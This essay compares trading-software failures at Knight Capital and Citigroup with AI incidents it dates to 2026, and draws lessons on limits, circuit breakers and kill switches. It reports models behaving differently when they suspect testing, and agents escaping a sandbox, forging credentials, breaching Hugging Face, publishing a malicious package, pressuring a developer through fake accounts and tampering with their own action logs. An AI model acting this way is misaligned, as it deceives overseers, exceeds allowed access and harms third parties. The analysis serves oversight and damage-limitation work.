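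An AI model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, explains that a model that can deceive and recognise tests might appear harmless in a test and act differently in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 per cent of test runs and underestimate the true rate by a factor of 25.

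This is an illustration, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and neither has to change what it does. Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of a test does change behaviour. In its own audits, it uses tools that examine a model's internal activity, and these linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little or nothing about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

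A belief that nothing is real could reduce the harm a model does, but it can also increase it. Anthropic's own incidents happened partly because models persuaded themselves that real companies were part of a simulation.

The uncertainty already affects how experts interpret improvements. During an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings so that they can look for test awareness even when a model doesn't mention it.

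## Whether the damage can be limited and the system stopped

When tests cannot fully predict how an AI system will behave, it matters more to limit the harm it does in use. Knight's case looks reassuring because its trading loss stopped at $461 million and trading on the exchange was close to normal by 10:15. Whether AI developers can count on a similar outcome depends on why the loss stopped there.

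### What limited Knight's loss

Knight's capital did not restrain the router, even though the firm could lose only the money it had. The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that automatically blocked orders, so the router could have kept trading long after the firm was insolvent. According to the SEC order, one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, but the router had none.

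The loss depended on how large the unwanted positions grew and how far prices moved against Knight before it closed them:

loss = size of positions × average adverse price change

Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reports a final trading loss of $461.1 million. That implies an average price change of about 7 per cent on positions of $6.65 billion. The positions grew until people stopped the orders.

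The price change was partly luck. Knight was long $3.5 billion and short $3.15 billion, so a 10 per cent market-wide fall would have cost it $350 million on its long positions and earned it $315 million on its short ones. If all the faulty orders had been purchases, the same fall would have added $665 million to the loss. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reports that the S&P 500 index of large companies fell only 0.3 per cent that day.

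Knight's capital mattered afterwards because it determined who would pay for the loss. Knight said in a statement carried by The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) that it had closed the entire position by 2 August. Customers and trading partners then lost confidence, and Knight Capital Group (2012) said the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to operate. On 6 August investors agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or roughly $1.50 a share. Existing shareholders therefore bore much of the loss, because they were left with a smaller stake in a weaker company. Without the rescue, some of the loss might have fallen on creditors and trading partners.

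The exchange could have shifted more of the loss to other traders by cancelling more trades. It found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Daily Maverick reported that it cancelled only trades priced at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Shares in Wizzard Software had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose as high as $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for that stock as $4.68, so a sale to Knight at $14 was cancelled but one at $4.60 stood. A year later Goldman Sachs made more than a million faulty options trades in 20 minutes, and the brokerage Themis Trading pointed out that the exchanges were going to cancel those.

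Much of a trading loss is a transfer to other traders, so the cost to society of Knight's $461 million loss was well below that figure. When Knight bought shares at an inflated price and sold them for less, other traders gained the difference. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones, and Fortune reported that other firms' computers had joined in when they detected the surge.

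The worst harms that Carlsmith and others expect from misaligned AI include people permanently losing control of their future to an AI system. Unlike in Knight's case, no other group of people would gain what was lost, and no exchange could cancel the result. This claim rests on argument, since no AI system has done this. The incidents of 2026 show only that smaller harms can also be irreversible. OpenAI reports that its agents copied private data held by Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete the dataset, but not any copies that strangers had already made.

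### What a $2 million limit would have done

Knight already had a suitable limit, but no software enforced it. The holding account with the $2 million limit collected trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's unfilled order, which is exactly what the faulty router produced. If Knight had linked the limit to the router, the calculation would have been:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

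$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

This assumes that the positions grew at a constant rate for 45 minutes and that each trade reached the account immediately. The rate was probably lower at first, when only one of the eight servers was faulty. At a tenth of the average rate, the limit would have tripped after about eight seconds. Even at the full average rate, with orders continuing for ten seconds after the limit tripped, the position would have reached about $27 million, and a 7 per cent loss on that is less than $2 million.

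Because the account also held positions from other sources, a strict limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, and firms are tempted to loosen a limit that does this often.

Since 2011 the market access rule had already required brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset capital threshold. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, and in March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed this. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

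A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the router was trading about 100 shares at a time. Splitting a large order into smaller ones also gets around such a limit. Some people object to trading limits as a model for AI because a learning system will learn to do this, but it requires no learning. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK regulator that supervises large banks, describes a case at Citigroup in 2018 in which an exchange rejected a purchase because it exceeded €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two, and the bank later upgraded its software to avoid such rejections.

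A cumulative limit, like the one on Knight's holding account, can't be evaded simply by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A system that learns might still find something the limit does not count, such as trades through another account. Whether people would notice and correct this depends on how well they are watching.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A trading error at Citigroup's London office on 2 May 2022 was a good test of automatic limits. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million worth of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but a price feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

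The software then produced 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these without scrolling down. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order. Missing data and market holidays stopped another $7 billion. Once selling began, automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.

The controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the order, but about $25 billion stayed active. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion because its trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day and the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. The bank lost $48 million. At the same ratio of loss to sales, selling the remaining $24.6 billion would have cost it about $840 million more.

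One more hard block, on the total value of an order, would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its threshold was $4 billion, but the bank had never installed it in London. Another control had suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 5 per cent, but Citigroup raised that threshold to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

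The people assigned to monitor trading did worse than the automatic blocks. One team received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. As the market fell, the team called other desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

### How long it took to notice

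The table compares these trading errors with the AI incidents of 2026.

| Incident | Start | When somebody noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | At the open | Between about 10:00 and 10:15 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 8:56 a.m. | 9:07 a.m. | 9:10 a.m. |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 8 July, when they regained internet access | 19 July, when OpenAI received the decisive alert | From 19 July, as OpenAI shut down the tests |
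| Anthropic's earliest case in its July report, 2026 | April | Late July | When the test run ended |

Knight's staff almost immediately saw the positions growing but spent half an hour or more working out the cause and what to do. At the AI companies, most of the delay came before anyone understood that something was wrong. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

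The agents' speed does not explain this, because Hugging Face counted only about five actions a minute, and a person watching could have kept up. But that person would first have had to know where to look, since the outside investigators found that 1,200 agents had sent about 70,000 messages on their improvised board. OpenAI already used AI models to monitor agents' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what had happened.

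In one of Anthropic's incidents, an automatic control caught the problem before Anthropic did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry. PyPI's security system flagged the package, and PyPI removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic discovered the incident only when it reviewed its records in July. Flagging the package did not require knowing that an AI model had written it, or why.

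### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules requiring US exchanges to pause trading in a stock if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, 2010). The rules at first covered only S&P 500 stocks, and regulators later extended them to others.

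On 1 August 2012 these circuit breakers paused trading in five stocks, according to Arab News, or at least six, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue In Early Swings*. Exchange staff also intervened manually in other stocks. Schapiro said the breakers had helped limit the accident's impact, in a statement quoted in *SEC* (2012), a news item by the law firm CMS.

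Single-stock circuit breakers did not stop Knight, which traded in 154 stocks. They are designed to protect the market from disorderly prices, whatever the cause, and they respond only to sudden moves. A stock that rises 1.5 per cent every five minutes gains about 14 per cent in 45 minutes without reaching the threshold of 10 per cent in five minutes. When a breaker did trip, it paused trading in that stock for everybody and left Knight's router free to trade the rest.

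A kill switch acts on the faulty system itself. At Knight, either the firm or the exchange could disconnect the router, but somebody had to decide to do it. Much research on AI safety aims at corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Knight's router did nothing to prevent a shutdown, so it was corrigible in this sense, but it still nearly ruined the firm before people understood the trouble well enough to act.

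OpenAI has since adopted a rule that deals with this kind of hesitation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight's technicians had no such instruction. But a fast system can do a lot in 30 minutes. At the rate Hugging Face counted, that is enough time for about 150 more actions. Knight's router would have added $4.4 billion of positions in the same time. OpenAI eventually wants to shut systems down automatically in severe cases.

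Stopping an AI agent may also leave more to clean up than stopping Knight's system did. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a blog essay by meelod that begins with Knight, argues that a shutdown plan has to cover the agent's passwords, the changes it has made and any actions already under way. Knight was left with unwanted shares, which it could sell. OpenAI's agents had forged administrator credentials and established a foothold on another company's servers, and ending their test runs did not by itself remove either.

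### Limits outside the model

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argues in a 2026 essay for GeekWire that developers should "bound what an agent can touch rather than what it wants", by setting limits in advance and enforcing them with software that the model does not control. He compares this to a household circuit breaker, which cuts the current without anyone having to know what caused the surge. He considers training a model to behave well insufficient, because a model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tasks still misbehaves in 1,000 of every million.

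Anthropic's incidents support Etzioni, because the models' false beliefs about their environment contributed to the attacks, and cutting the connection would have worked whatever the models believed. He also answers the worry that AI acts too fast for people by pointing out that markets are fast too, and their circuit breakers trip automatically.

OpenAI's incident is a harder case for Etzioni's argument. OpenAI had tested the boundary around its agents, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service they needed for installing software. Unlike a circuit breaker, a limit on a capable AI agent has to withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses. Knight's router would have had no way around an enforced $2 million limit. Etzioni replies that people who think no barrier can hold are treating AI as omnipotent. That is a fair answer to such an extreme view, but OpenAI's agents escaped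 even though they were far from omnipotent.

Several barriers are better than one, and OpenAI is adding controls so that a single breach does not give access to the internet. If three barriers each stop nine attempts in ten, and their failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. But agents that communicate can share a successful method. When one of OpenAI's agents found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours, according to Forlini. Once a method has spread like this, the barriers offer little protection until somebody fixes the vulnerability.

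In some settings, no one can enforce a limit on all sides. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, warns in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war", and that battlefields have no equivalent of a market's circuit breakers. An exchange can halt trading because every order on it passes through its systems, but opposing armies have no such intermediary. An AI developer can halt models that run on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded, and whoever runs a copy chooses its limits.

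A circuit breaker also needs something to measure. meelod points out that markets produce prices continuously, while an AI system that makes biased hiring decisions or misleading medical summaries may do slow, scattered harm with "no obvious 'price band' to trip". The essay still recommends limits for AI, but says developers must choose them for each use, which might mean capping one agent's spending or blocking another from sending messages outside the company.

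Agents that break into computer systems leave measurable traces. Unusual use of login credentials triggered the alert that finally exposed OpenAI's agents, and two weeks earlier their heavy use of the software-installation service had crashed it. Limits on credential use or on requests to that service could have tripped sooner. But the agents must not be able to alter the measurements. The outside investigators told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They were trying to fool the software they thought would score their test, but a circuit breaker that relied on the same logs could have missed what they were doing.
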